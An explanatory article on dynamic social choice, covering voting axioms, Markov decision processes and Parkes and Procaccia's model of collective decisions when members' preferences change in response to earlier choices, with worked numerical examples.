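# Dynamic social choice: collective decisions when preferences change over time

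## From one fixed set of preferences to preferences that change

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Elections are the usual example, but the same mathematics applies to a committee awarding a grant or a parliament setting a tax rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who argued for rival voting methods. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form. He started from properties a good method should have and asked which methods have them.

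Dynamic social choice is a younger branch that studies groups that decide repeatedly. Members' preferences may change between decisions, sometimes because of what the group has just decided. Nearly all of the branch's vocabulary comes from the static theory.

### The static theory

The static theory starts with a list of people, called agents or voters, and a list of alternatives. Each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst, and everyone's rankings at one moment form a preference profile. A social choice function is a rule that picks one winning alternative for every possible profile. A social welfare function instead returns a whole ranking for the group. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, point out that a social choice function must pick exactly one winner even when two alternatives are equally good, so it needs an arbitrary tie-breaker, and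 that it does not rank the losers.

Suppose three members of a campaigning organisation have to pick one of three causes, A, B or C. Their rankings, best first, are:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: B, A, C

Each voter could have held any of six strict rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. A social choice function can be written as a table with 216 rows and a winner in each. There are 3^216 such tables, most of them absurd. Axioms, which are conditions a decision rule must meet, reduce the number.

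Some axioms apply to one profile at a time. *Pareto optimality* forbids choosing an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers. All three voters rank B above C, so C cannot win. *Unanimity* is weaker and requires only that an alternative win if everyone ranks it first. It doesn't apply to this profile, but it would if voter 1 moved B to the top. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and a rule is *Condorcet consistent* if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. B beats A by two votes to one and C by three to zero, so a Condorcet-consistent rule picks B.

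Other axioms constrain how the rows of the table relate to each other. Under *anonymity*, the winner stays the same if voters 1 and 2 exchange rankings. Under *neutrality*, if A and B trade places in every ranking, they also trade places in the result. Under *monotonicity*, a winner that gains support still wins, so if B wins and voter 1 then lifts B above A and changes nothing else, B remains the winner. *Ontoness* means that every alternative wins in at least one profile, which excludes an organisation that backs A whatever its members think. *Nondictatorship* means that no voter's first choice wins in every profile. In the example, B is the favourite of voters 2 and 3, but this does not make either of them a dictator, because a dictator's first choice would win in all 216 rows.

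These conditions overlap. In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, which much of the later literature builds on, Parkes and Procaccia note that Pareto optimality and Condorcet consistency each imply unanimity, and that any of the three implies ontoness. Condorcet consistency also excludes dictators, but Pareto optimality does not. A rule that always picks voter 1's favorite option is Pareto optimal, because there is no other option that everyone, including voter 1, would prefer.

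If voter 3 changes her mind and ranks the causes C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The same profile shows why a rule with a single winner needs a tie-breaker. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings with different owners. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change with the renaming, and no single cause can satisfy both. These problems largely disappear with only two alternatives. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule, with ties allowed, is the only rule for two alternatives that accepts every profile and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive (a stronger form of monotonicity, under which one changed vote is enough to break a tie).

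The remaining axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, applies to social welfare functions. It requires the group's ranking of any two alternatives to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates it by comparing the cyclical profile with one in which voter 1 ranks B, A, C, voter 2 ranks C, A, B, and voter 3 ranks B, C, A. In both profiles voter 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A, so the group must rank A and C the same way both times. The Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, violates this axiom. In the cyclical profile every cause gets six points, so A and C tie. In the second profile C still has six points but A has five, so C ranks above A even though the voters changed only the position of B.

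Arrow's theorem shows that with more than two alternatives, no social welfare function can meet five conditions at once: accepting every profile, always returning a proper ranking, ranking x above y whenever every voter does, satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives, and having no dictator.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is the counterpart for social choice functions. If a rule accepts every profile and at least three alternatives can win under it, then either it is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) proved this for voting systems without an element of chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published his version in 1975. In a Borda example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with fifteen voters and four alternatives, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter, whose true ranking is y,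 x, z, w, can submit x, y, w, z instead. Then x beats z by 52 to 51, a result she prefers. Parkes and Procaccia take the theorem as a reason to leave honest reporting out of their dynamic model. This is a limitation, since a voter who meets the same people every month has more occasions to mislead them than one who votes once.

### Where the fixed profile enters

The static theory does not fully account for changing preferences. It describes a decision rule as a table with one row for each possible combination of voters' rankings. If voter 3's ranking changes, the group can look up the decision in a different row, but the theory treats the rows as alternative preferences voters could have at a single time, not as preferences they hold one after another.

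In Arrow's framework, the people and the alternatives stay fixed, and each profile is a set of rankings that these people might have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the alternative profiles as other possible worlds. Arrow wanted a rule that a group could adopt before anyone knew the members' preferences, so it had to work for any profile. He was not considering how preferences change over time. A social choice function takes one profile and returns one winner. It does not specify which profile comes next, how likely that profile is, or whether the winner influenced it.

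The economist Ian Little raised a version of this problem in 1952. He wrote that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new social ranking need not bear any particular relation to the old one. Amartya Sen, and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, argued that the real issue was whether social rankings for different preference profiles should be linked at all. Someone who agrees with Little can keep Arrow's many profiles and drop the axioms that link them.

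When a group decides repeatedly, these links have a practical meaning they lacked in Arrow's setting, because the two profiles may be last month's and this month's. For example, if members come to like whatever they chose last time and otherwise keep their rankings as they were, a monotonic rule will go on choosing the same thing forever, even though monotonicity looks sensible in the static theory.

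Axioms that apply to a single profile depend more directly on that profile being fixed. Pareto optimality excludes C if every voter currently prefers B to C, regardless of how the choice affects their later rankings. Kulkarni and Neth object to the axiom for this reason.

### Four meanings of "changing preferences"

The simplest case is drift, in which people's rankings change for reasons unrelated to the group's decisions, such as growing older, losing a job or reading the news. Such change is called exogenous. In an extreme version, studied by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, the same people face a series of decisions, and their preferences in each one are independent of their preferences in the others. Parkes and Procaccia contrast this work with their own. When change is exogenous, the planner's choices cannot affect the next profile, so if she cares only about the sum of how well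 each decision goes, she loses nothing by taking the decisions one at a time.

People also change their views in response to the views of those they are connected to, a process described by models of opinion dynamics. Classical models represent an opinion as a number or a list of numbers, whereas *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) uses rankings. It treats the possible rankings as points in a separate network, where two rankings are linked if they differ by one elementary change, such as splitting a tie. As people influence each other, they move between these points, and the group may settle on a ranking that nobody held at the start. This influence is also exogenous if the group's decisions don't affect it, but unlike drift, it makes one person's ranking depend on another's.

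That dependence can cause problems even for nondictatorship, an axiom that looks harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical committee of three that votes by majority on each pair of options. One member, Zelig, has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. Two of the three rankings are therefore always identical, and whenever Zelig prefers x to y, so does the committee. He fits Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he only copies other people's preferences. Arrow imposed nondictatorship together with the requirement that the rule accept every profile of preferences, but social influence can make many profiles impossible.

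Preferences can also change in response to the decisions themselves, which is called endogenous change. Parkes and Procaccia's main example is MoveOn, an online advocacy group in the United States that had more than five million members and a handful of staff when they wrote. MoveOn acts on a cause very soon after choosing it. The campaign usually changes how members see the issues, and that ought to affect which cause comes next. The same happens in a software project such as Debian, where each new feature alters what the developers want to build next, and on a website that recommends products, where users try the recommended item and move it up or down in their ratings. The planner cannot consider each decision in isolation, because each choice helps determine the preferences by which people will judge the next one. Most of the hard questions in dynamic social choice come from this dependence.

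The phrase sometimes covers a fourth situation, in which preferences stay fixed but members join or leave, or votes come in gradually. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, study a planner who watches votes arrive before a deadline and must decide when the lead is large enough to stop. They tested their rule on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain organisation whose token holders vote on proposals. With an error tolerance of 2%, the rule would have settled the median referendum on day 11 of a 28-day voting period, 15 days sooner than Polkadot's own mechanism. Each voter in the model has one fixed opinion, which the planner is trying to learn, so the model has little bearing on people who change their minds.

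### Markov decision processes

To handle change in response to decisions, a model has to record what the situation is now, what the planner can do, and where each action may lead. The standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
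- a reward R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. If earlier history matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

A policy π specifies the action π(s) to take in each state s. Some treatments also allow policies that pick actions at random. One is *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), which models the development of a whole society as an MDP. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much, and so on. Because γ is below 1, an endless stream of rewards has a finite total. For example, 2 points at every step forever are worth 2 / (1 − γ).

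The value of following policy π from state s onwards satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′)

where the sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being in a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the process goes next. For the best possible policy the equation becomes

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V\*(s′) ]

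which means that in every state the planner takes the action with the highest total of present reward and discounted future value. In a finite MDP without further constraints, some policy that never randomises is always optimal, and Parkes and Procaccia note that a computer can find it efficiently by linear programming.

A case with two states is small enough to solve by hand. The members of a campaigning group are either united or divided. Each month the organiser either runs a campaign or spends the month talking with members.

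| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Campaign | 10 | United or divided, with probability ½ each |
| United | Talk | 0 | United |
| Divided | Campaign | 2 | Divided |
| Divided | Talk | 0 | United |

Let γ = ½, and write U and D for the values of the two states. Try the policy of campaigning when the members are united and talking when they are divided. The Bellman equation gives

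U = 10 + ½ × (½U + ½D)

D = 0 + ½U

Substituting the second line into the first gives U = 10 + ¼U + ⅛U, so U = 16 and D = 8. The policy is optimal because the other action is worth less in each state. Talking to united members is worth 0 + ½ × 16 = 8, which is less than 16, and campaigning with divided members is worth 2 + ½ × 8 = 6, which is less than 8.

An organiser who always takes the larger immediate reward would campaign every month. Her values are D = 4 and U = 14⅔, so she does worse from either starting point. Once her members fall out, she collects 2 points a month and never brings them back together.

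The answer depends on γ, the weight given to the future. Talking to divided members is better only when γ is above 2/9. Below that, the organiser should take her 2 points and leave the members divided, even though the facts about the group are the same. The members' own preferences don't determine γ, and Kulkarni and Neth leave the choice of it open.

"United" and "divided" are crude summaries of what the members want. Parkes and Procaccia's social choice MDP uses the full preference profile as the state and the alternatives as the actions, so a policy is a social choice function.

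## Preferences as the state of a decision process

An organisation like MoveOn needs a rule for choosing a cause that covers any preferences its members might come to hold and accounts for how each choice affects their later preferences. Parkes and Procaccia (2013) designed the social choice Markov decision process (MDP) for this problem.

### How the model works

An organisation has n members and m alternatives. In each period the planner looks at the profile (the state), picks an alternative (the action) and collects a reward. The members then revise their rankings.

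Each member i has a transition model Pᵢ, which gives the probability of her moving to any new ranking. It depends only on the ranking she holds now and on the alternative that has just won. Once the winner is fixed, the members move independently of each other, so the probability of the next profile is a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | s₁, a) × P₂(s′₂ | s₂, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, a)

where sᵢ is member i's ranking in profile s. Members can affect each other only through the planner, who may pick a different alternative because of what they want.

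MoveOn's staff could not write a separate transition model for each of five million members, so Parkes and Procaccia imagine them sorting the members by features such as "moderate" or "progressive" and using one model for each group. Members who share a transition model are of the same type. They can hold opposite rankings, but if two of them hold the same ranking, a given campaign has the same probability of moving each of them to any other ranking.

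A policy in this model is a social choice function only if it is deterministic and does not depend on history. Parkes and Procaccia accept both restrictions because they can then ask whether any given policy is Pareto optimal or dictatorial.

The planner also supplies a reward function, which the static theory lacks. It might give a point whenever the planner's favourite alternative wins, or whenever the winner is a Condorcet winner. The policy with the highest discounted reward may violate axioms the members care about, so Parkes and Procaccia look for the best policy among those that satisfy a given axiom. They also want a computer to find it in reasonable time.

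They illustrate the model with three members and two alternatives, x and y. With only two alternatives, a member's favourite determines her whole ranking, so xyx denotes the profile in which members 1 and 3 prefer x and member 2 prefers y. Members 1 and 2 are of one type, and each switches favourite whenever x wins. Member 3 is of another type. When x wins, she continues to prefer x if she already did, and otherwise switches from y to x with probability ½.

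Suppose the profile is xyy and x wins. Member 1 moves to y, member 2 moves to x, and member 3 moves to x with probability ½. The next profile is yxx with probability 1 × 1 × ½ = ½, and otherwise it is yxy.

### Counting people instead of naming them

There are m! possible rankings of m alternatives, so n members can form (m!)ⁿ profiles. With three alternatives and ten members, that is 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 profiles. Solving the Bellman equation profile by profile soon takes too long as the number of members grows.

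Most of these profiles differ only in who holds which ranking. If ten members are of one type, the planner loses nothing by recording only how many hold each ranking. If four of them prefer y and each moves to x with probability ½, the chance that exactly two move is 6/16, whichever four they are. With several types, the planner needs a separate count for each type.

Two profiles belong to the same class if swapping rankings among members of the same type turns one into the other. In the three-member illustration, the eight profiles form six classes: xxx, xxy, yyx and yyy are each in a class of their own, xyx and yxx share a class, and so do xyy and yxy. When x wins, the chance of moving into the class of xyx and yxx is 0 + ½ from xyy and ½ + 0 from yxy. The totals are equal, so the planner can treat each class as a single state.

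For this to work, the rewards must also be the same within each class. Parkes and Procaccia ensure this by requiring an *anonymous* reward function, meaning that rewards don't change when members exchange rankings. A 2001 result by Zinkevich and Balch then guarantees that some optimal policy picks the same winner throughout each class, and a computer can find this policy by solving the smaller MDP.

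For ten members of one type and three alternatives, the number of classes is the number of ways to distribute ten people over six rankings, which is 15! / (10! × 5!) = 3,003. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Members | Alternatives | Types | Profiles | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 10 | 3 | 2, with five members each | 60,466,176 | 63,504 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | about 6.3 × 10¹³ | 92,561,040 |
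| 100 | 3 | 1 | about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 96,560,646 |
| 5 million | 3 | 1 | 6 to the power 5,000,000 | about 2.6 × 10³¹ |

In their proofs, Parkes and Procaccia use a cruder upper bound of (n + 1) to the power k × m! classes for k types, which they describe as far from tight. For ten members, three alternatives and two types, the bound is about 3.1 trillion, more than the number of profiles. But it's enough to show that the number of classes grows no faster than a fixed power of n when the numbers of alternatives and types are held constant.

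That is what "polynomial time" means in their theorems, and it is far from fast. With one type and three alternatives, the number of classes grows roughly as n⁵, and with four alternatives as n²³. The last row of the table is MoveOn, their running example, with just three causes and everyone of the same type. Its MDP has 10³¹ states, which is too many for any computer to solve. An organisation of that size would have to use approximate shares instead of exact counts, and the theorems do not cover approximations. Parkes and Procaccia report no experiments.

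### Axioms that apply one profile at a time

An axiom is *local* if it can be written as a list of permitted alternatives for each profile that doesn't depend on what the policy does at other profiles. Unanimity, Pareto optimality, Condorcet consistency and Smith consistency are all local. Smith consistency extends Condorcet consistency to majority cycles by requiring the winner to come from the smallest set of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside the set. A local axiom is *anonymous* if the permitted alternatives stay the same when members exchange rankings. All four of these axioms are anonymous.

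Parkes and Procaccia's main theorem is that a computer can find, in time polynomial in n, an optimal policy that satisfies any given anonymous local axiom, provided that the reward function is anonymous and the numbers of alternatives and types are constant. The proof attaches a huge penalty to every forbidden choice. The axiom forbids the same choices in every state of a class, so the penalties preserve the classes, and the computer solves the smaller MDP as before. Handling several such axioms at once is no harder, because the planner keeps only the alternatives that all of them permit.

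The three-member illustration can show what an axiom costs. Parkes and Procaccia specify only what happens when x wins, so assume that all rankings stay as they are when y wins. Suppose the planner gets 1 point whenever x wins and nothing when y wins, with a discount factor of ½. Then the best policies have these values:

| Starting profile | No axiom | Unanimity | Condorcet consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
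| xxx | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| xxy | 2 | 1½ | 1 |
| xyx or yxx | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| xyy or yxy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| yyx | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| yyy | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without an axiom, the planner always picks x. Unanimity requires her to pick y at yyy, and the group then stays at yyy forever. It also leaves her worse off at xxy, because picking x there leads to yyy half the time. Condorcet consistency leaves her no choice in any state, because with two alternatives and three voters there is always a majority winner.

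A single policy achieves every value in a column, so the planner can choose the best policy without knowing the starting profile. Parkes and Procaccia call such a policy uniformly optimal. One exists under every local axiom, because a local axiom fixes the permitted choices in each profile before the planner chooses anything.

### Axioms that link profiles

Ontoness requires every alternative to win in at least one profile. If a policy picks x in seven of the eight profiles, it cannot pick x in the eighth. Whether it may pick x in one profile therefore depends on its choices in the others, so no list of permitted alternatives for each profile can express the axiom. Nondictatorship is nonlocal for a similar reason. A policy may give member 1 her favourite in any particular profile, as long as it does not do so in every profile.

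Finding the best onto policy by brute force is impractical. For every possible choice of m profiles, a computer would have to force a different alternative to win in each profile and solve the resulting MDP, and there are far too many choices. Forcing a winner in one profile also breaks up the classes of profiles that share a state. If y has to win at xyx but not at yxx, the planner can no longer treat the two as one state.

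Parkes and Procaccia repair the damage with a procedure they call *Carve-Out*. It splits each group of members according to the rankings they hold in the chosen profile. They give an example with ten members and three alternatives, in which members 1 to 4 are one type, 5 to 8 another, and 9 and 10 a third. In the chosen profile the members rank the alternatives as follows:

| Members | Type | Ranking |
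|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | first | x, y, z |
| 3, 4 | first | y, z, x |
| 5, 6, 7 | second | z, y, x |
| 8 | second | z, x, y |
| 9 | third | x, y, z |
| 10 | third | z, y, x |

Each row becomes a separate group. Member 10 ranks the alternatives as members 5, 6 and 7 do, but she is in a different group because she reacts to decisions differently. Everyone within a group now holds the same ranking, so changing any member's ranking would change her group's count. The chosen profile is therefore the only one in its class, and the planner can fix its winner without affecting any other profile. However, this enlarges the MDP, in this example from 333,396 classes to 5,334,336.

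To find the best onto policy, the computer tries one profile from each class in turn, requires the first alternative to win there, and separates that profile from its class. It repeats this with the new classes for the second alternative, and continues until every alternative has a profile in which it must win. It finds the best policy for each combination of profiles and keeps the best overall. One profile per class is enough because any other profile in the class would give the same problem with members of the same type relabelled.

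Each carve-out multiplies the number of groups by at most m!, and the search performs m of them. A single type with three alternatives can therefore split into as many as 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 groups. That number does not depend on n, so the running time is still polynomial. But in an organisation with ten members, each member may end up in a separate group. There are then as many classes as profiles, so the method does not make the problem any smaller.

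Ruling out dictators this way would be worse, because there are n possible dictators and n carve-outs could leave everyone in a separate group. Parkes and Procaccia instead rule out a whole type at once, using a profile in which all members of one type rank x first and everyone else ranks y first. If x wins, nobody outside the type is a dictator; if y wins, nobody inside it is; and if a third alternative wins, there is no dictator. Members of the same type hold the same ranking in this profile, so the profile is already alone in its class and needs no carving out. The algorithm follows each possibility in turn until at most one type could contain a dictator.

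If that type has two or more members, none of them can be a dictator. Suppose Ann and Bob are of the same type and have different favourites. If they exchange rankings, the new profile is in the same class as the old one, so a policy that treats each class as a unit picks the same winner. If either were a dictator, the winner would have changed. The ordinary optimal policy therefore already satisfies the axiom when every type has at least two members. If the remaining type has only one member, the computer tries one profile from each class, separating it from the rest of the class and forbidding her favourite there.

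In the three-member illustration, only member 3 could be a dictator. The algorithm considers the profile xxy, in which members 1 and 2 prefer x and member 3 prefers y. Choosing x there goes against member 3's preference. Since members 1 and 2 also share a type, the algorithm can then solve the MDP without further search. If the planner gets a point whenever x wins, the solution is to pick x in every profile, so nobody is a dictator.

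Nonlocal axioms also make the best policy depend on the starting profile. Parkes and Procaccia show this with an example in which all members are of one type and every profile is equally likely to come next, whatever the planner does. With eight profiles, a discount factor of ½ and a planner who gets a point whenever x wins, ontoness requires her to pick y in at least one profile. If she picks y in exactly one, the policy is worth ⅞ when the group starts in that profile and 1⅞ when it starts in any other. She should therefore pick y in a profile other than the starting one, so no single policy is best for every start. Parkes and Procaccia take the starting profile as given, on the grounds that MoveOn could ask its members for their rankings.

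In the published version of their paper, Parkes and Procaccia call their result on ontoness and nondictatorship a "proof of concept" and rate their result on local axioms as far more important. They leave open whether a computer can handle monotonicity, neutrality or anonymity in polynomial time. Anonymity isn't guaranteed even though the rewards and the local axioms are anonymous, because an optimal policy is only sure to treat members alike if they are of the same type. For example, the profiles xxy and xyx both have two votes for x and one for y, but they lead to different futures, so the planner may have reason to pick different winners.

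One way around this is to search only scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, as the Borda count does. With m constant, the number of distinct scoring rules is polynomial in n, and Parkes and Procaccia point out that a computer can try them all. Scoring rules treat all members alike and, apart from tie-breaking, all alternatives alike. They are also monotonic as long as a higher place never gets fewer points. These nonlocal axioms therefore hold automatically, but the best scoring rule may yield much less reward than the best policy overall.

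### What the model assumes, and what later work relaxes

Parkes and Procaccia take the transition models as given. They suggest that an organisation could estimate them with machine learning or with methods from marketing and psychology, and claim that even a coarse division into a few types would improve on what MoveOn does now. They offer no evidence for this claim, and it isn't obvious, because a planner with the wrong transition model may give up reward today for a change in preferences that never comes. Kulkarni and Neth also assume that the planner knows how preferences change.

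Independence between members is a strong assumption because it makes a large group's response quite predictable. If 100 members each switch independently with probability ½, there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 switch. If they copied each other, all or none might switch. Kulkarni and Neth allow any transition probabilities between whole profiles, which covers copying, but they give no algorithm. Without independence, the planner needs some other structure to keep the problem small.

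The model in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (Csóka and Viczián, 2026) includes a public state that everyone observes and that can affect how each person's preferences change, so a news event can move many people's preferences in the same direction. Given the public state and the decision, each person's preferences still change independently of everyone else's. Csóka and Viczián call this independence "a substantive assumption".

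In Parkes and Procaccia's framework, a policy is no longer a social choice function if the state includes past winners, and the axioms have to be reworked. But suppose the state leaves out history, and two-thirds of the members always prefer A while one-third always prefer B. The state then never changes, so the policy picks the same alternative forever and cannot give the minority a turn. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) studies decision problems with several stakeholders and allows the policy to depend on the full history. A memoryless policy is always enough to maximise a single discounted total, but a planner who also wants to be fair to each stakeholder may need a policy that takes past decisions into account.

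In this model, the members and alternatives stay fixed. Parkes and Procaccia argue that people joining and leaving MoveOn do not much alter the proportions of the types. That is plausible if people come and go for reasons unrelated to their preferences, but much less plausible if a campaign drives away the members who opposed it. They concede that fixed alternatives are harder to defend and suggest bundling them into lasting categories. For example, MoveOn could choose between the environment and human rights, and Debian between work on the user interface and on efficiency. Bundling works badly when choosing an option uses it up, as when Debian's developers build a particular feature. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) describes models in which the available options depend on earlier choices, for instance because a group can carry out each project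 only once.

Their survey also suggests why so little work extends the social choice MDP directly. They call preferences *adaptive* if the change is endogenous and *non-adaptive* if it is exogenous. They cite several papers on public projects and one on repeated voting for non-adaptive preferences, but only Parkes and Procaccia for adaptive ones.

Other research addresses honest reporting, which the social choice MDP leaves aside. In *One-Sided Matching with Dynamic Preferences*, Hosseini (2015) considers a planner who repeatedly assigns objects, such as shifts or courses, to people whose rankings may change in response to earlier assignments. A standard method, random serial dictatorship, puts people in a random order and lets each take her favourite remaining object. Nobody gains by lying if this happens only once, but when it is repeated, someone may accept a worse object now to steer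 later preferences and assignments in her favour. Hosseini restores honesty by adjusting people's places in the order according to past assignments, so the policy is no longer memoryless.

However, Hosseini also shows that even if people's utility functions are restricted and honesty need only be a person's best response when everyone else is honest, no optimal policy always meets this requirement. An optimal policy can meet it under further restrictions, for example if people think only about the present round, or if they lose interest in an object once they have had it, like members of a book club.

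Guo and Hörner's *Dynamic Allocation without Money* studies one person whose need for a good switches at random between two levels. The planner entitles him to claim a certain number of units in a row, so claiming one he hardly needs uses up part of his allowance. This leads him to reveal his need honestly, but the allocation becomes less efficient over time. Csóka and Viczián study a mechanism that uses payments instead. Each person can guarantee himself a particular level of expected utility by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and these guaranteed levels add up to the highest expected total the group could achieve. The mechanism works over a finite number of periods and requires payments, which rules it out for an organisation like MoveOn.

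Dropping the limits on alternatives and types has proved harder. Parkes and Procaccia considered estimating the value of a profile as a sum of simple functions, each involving only a few members, but found that the method fails because axioms such as ontoness involve all the members at once. Robbel, Oliehoek and Kochenderfer (2015), in *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming*, extend this kind of approximation to problems in which the number of neighbours in a given condition matters but their identities do not. They used it to control the spread of a disease through a densely connected network of 50 nodes, whose nodes influence each other. Their method does not impose voting axioms, so it does not resolve the problem Parkes and Procaccia found.

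The assumption of a few types is also useful elsewhere. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) looks for the sequence of winners with the highest total welfare among those that represent groups of voters in proportion to their size. This problem is hard even if preferences never change, but it becomes manageable when the voters fall into a few types whose members react alike in every round.

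A last difficulty is that a policy can satisfy ontoness through its choices at profiles that never occur. In the three-member illustration, suppose that the group starts at xxx and the planner always wants x to win. If she picks x every time, members 1 and 2 switch back and forth while member 3 doesn't change, so the profile alternates between xxx and yyx. She can satisfy ontoness by specifying that y wins at yyy, but the group never reaches that profile, so y never wins.

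Parkes and Procaccia acknowledge that a policy can count as nondictatorial even though the same member gets her favourite in every profile that can arise. Local axioms avoid this problem, because a policy that satisfies one in every profile also satisfies it in those that arise. Nonlocal axioms could be required only over reachable profiles, but the policy determines which profiles are reachable. Parkes and Procaccia leave open how to compute the best policy under such a requirement.

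## What the planner is asked to maximise

A planner in an MDP needs a score for how good each result is, because she has to decide whether to accept a worse result this month for a better one next month. Parkes and Procaccia describe such an explicit objective as new to social choice.

Besides rewarding a win for the planner's favourite or for a Condorcet winner, they suggest rewarding a win for an alternative that a majority or everyone ranks first. Later work uses finer measures, such as the number of members whose first choice wins or the sum of the members' utilities, where a utility is a number representing how much a member values an alternative.

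These rewards can disagree even about a single decision. Suppose seven members choose between three causes:

| Members | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A has the most first places. B is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by four to three and C by five to two. C has the highest total utility, with 42 against 29 for B and 18 for A. A planner that only wants its own favourite to be chosen doesn't use any of these figures.

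The rewards also give the planner different reasons to change people's minds. If she gets a point for each Condorcet winner, she gains nothing by persuading more than a bare majority. If she counts first places, she gains by persuading more members until everyone agrees, but it makes no difference which cause they agree on. If she adds up utilities, she gains whenever members become more enthusiastic about the winning cause, even if nobody's ranking changes.

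The planner can combine utilities in ways other than a sum. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* uses a family of averages ranging from the utility of the worst-off person, through the geometric and ordinary means, to the utility of the best-off. With two people, utilities of 1 and 9 have a higher ordinary mean than 4 and 4 (5 against 4), but a lower geometric mean (3 against 4) and a lower minimum (1 against 4). Which averages make sense depends on which comparisons of utility between people are meaningful.

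### Distance from consensus

Boutilier and Procaccia (2012), in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, connect the count of first places to an older way of justifying voting rules, whose central idea comes from Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). A voting rule is *distance rationalizable* if it always picks an alternative that is as close as possible to being a consensus winner. Applying this definition requires a notion of consensus and a measure of the distance between two profiles. Boutilier and Procaccia take consensus to mean that everyone ranks the same alternative first.

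The simplest distance between two profiles is the number of members whose rankings differ. If k of the n members rank x first, the other n − k have to change their rankings before everyone ranks x first. The alternative with the most first places is therefore the closest to unanimity, and plurality rule picks it.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko had shown that every rule that satisfies unanimity has some distance that rationalises it, so the idea excludes very few rules unless the distances are restricted. Boutilier and Procaccia consider only distances that are calculated for each member and then added up. For a member with a given ranking, let d be the distance from that ranking to the nearest one with x on top.

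They then build a social choice MDP in which this distance has a meaning. The planner gets 1 point for each member whose first choice wins. When x wins, each member who does not already rank it first moves to her nearest ranking with x on top with probability p, and otherwise keeps her ranking. If the planner goes on choosing x, such a member costs her a point in every period until she comes round. The expected discounted loss L satisfies

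L = 1 + γ × (1 − p) × L

because the planner loses a point now and, with probability 1 − p, faces the same loss one period later. Boutilier and Procaccia set p so that L equals the distance d:

p = (1/γ) × (1/d − (1 − γ))

If every member already ranked x first, choosing x forever would be worth n / (1 − γ). From any other profile, it is worth that amount minus the sum of the members' distances. The best policy that never changes the winner therefore picks the alternative closest to unanimity.

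The planner can't do better by choosing y for a while and then x than by choosing x from the start, because the distances obey the triangle inequality. When a member moves to put y on top, she gets closer to x by at most the distance she has just moved, so going through y never shortens the total distance she has to move.

The theorem covers every distance of this kind. Let D be the largest distance between any two rankings. If γ is above 1 − 1/D, there is a social choice MDP whose optimal deterministic policies are exactly the voting rules that the distance rationalises. The condition on γ keeps p above zero.

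The Borda count is an example. With three alternatives it can give 2, 1 and 0 points, and the matching distance adds up how many points each alternative gains or loses when a ranking changes. Moving the winner to the top means swapping it with the member's old favourite. The distance is 2 if the winner was second and 4 if it was third. No two rankings are more than 4 apart, so γ must be above 0.75. With γ = 0.9, the probabilities of moving the winner to the top are:

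- (1/2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.444 if it was second
- (1/4 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.167 if it was third

Suppose three members rank the causes A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Full agreement would be worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50.

| Cause chosen every time | Borda points | Reward now | Total distance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 6 | 44 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 16 | 34 |

The planner picks B, as the Borda count does, even though a majority ranks A first and A would give her a higher reward today. A's supporters rank B second and come to accept it fairly quickly, while B's supporters rank A last and are slow to accept it.

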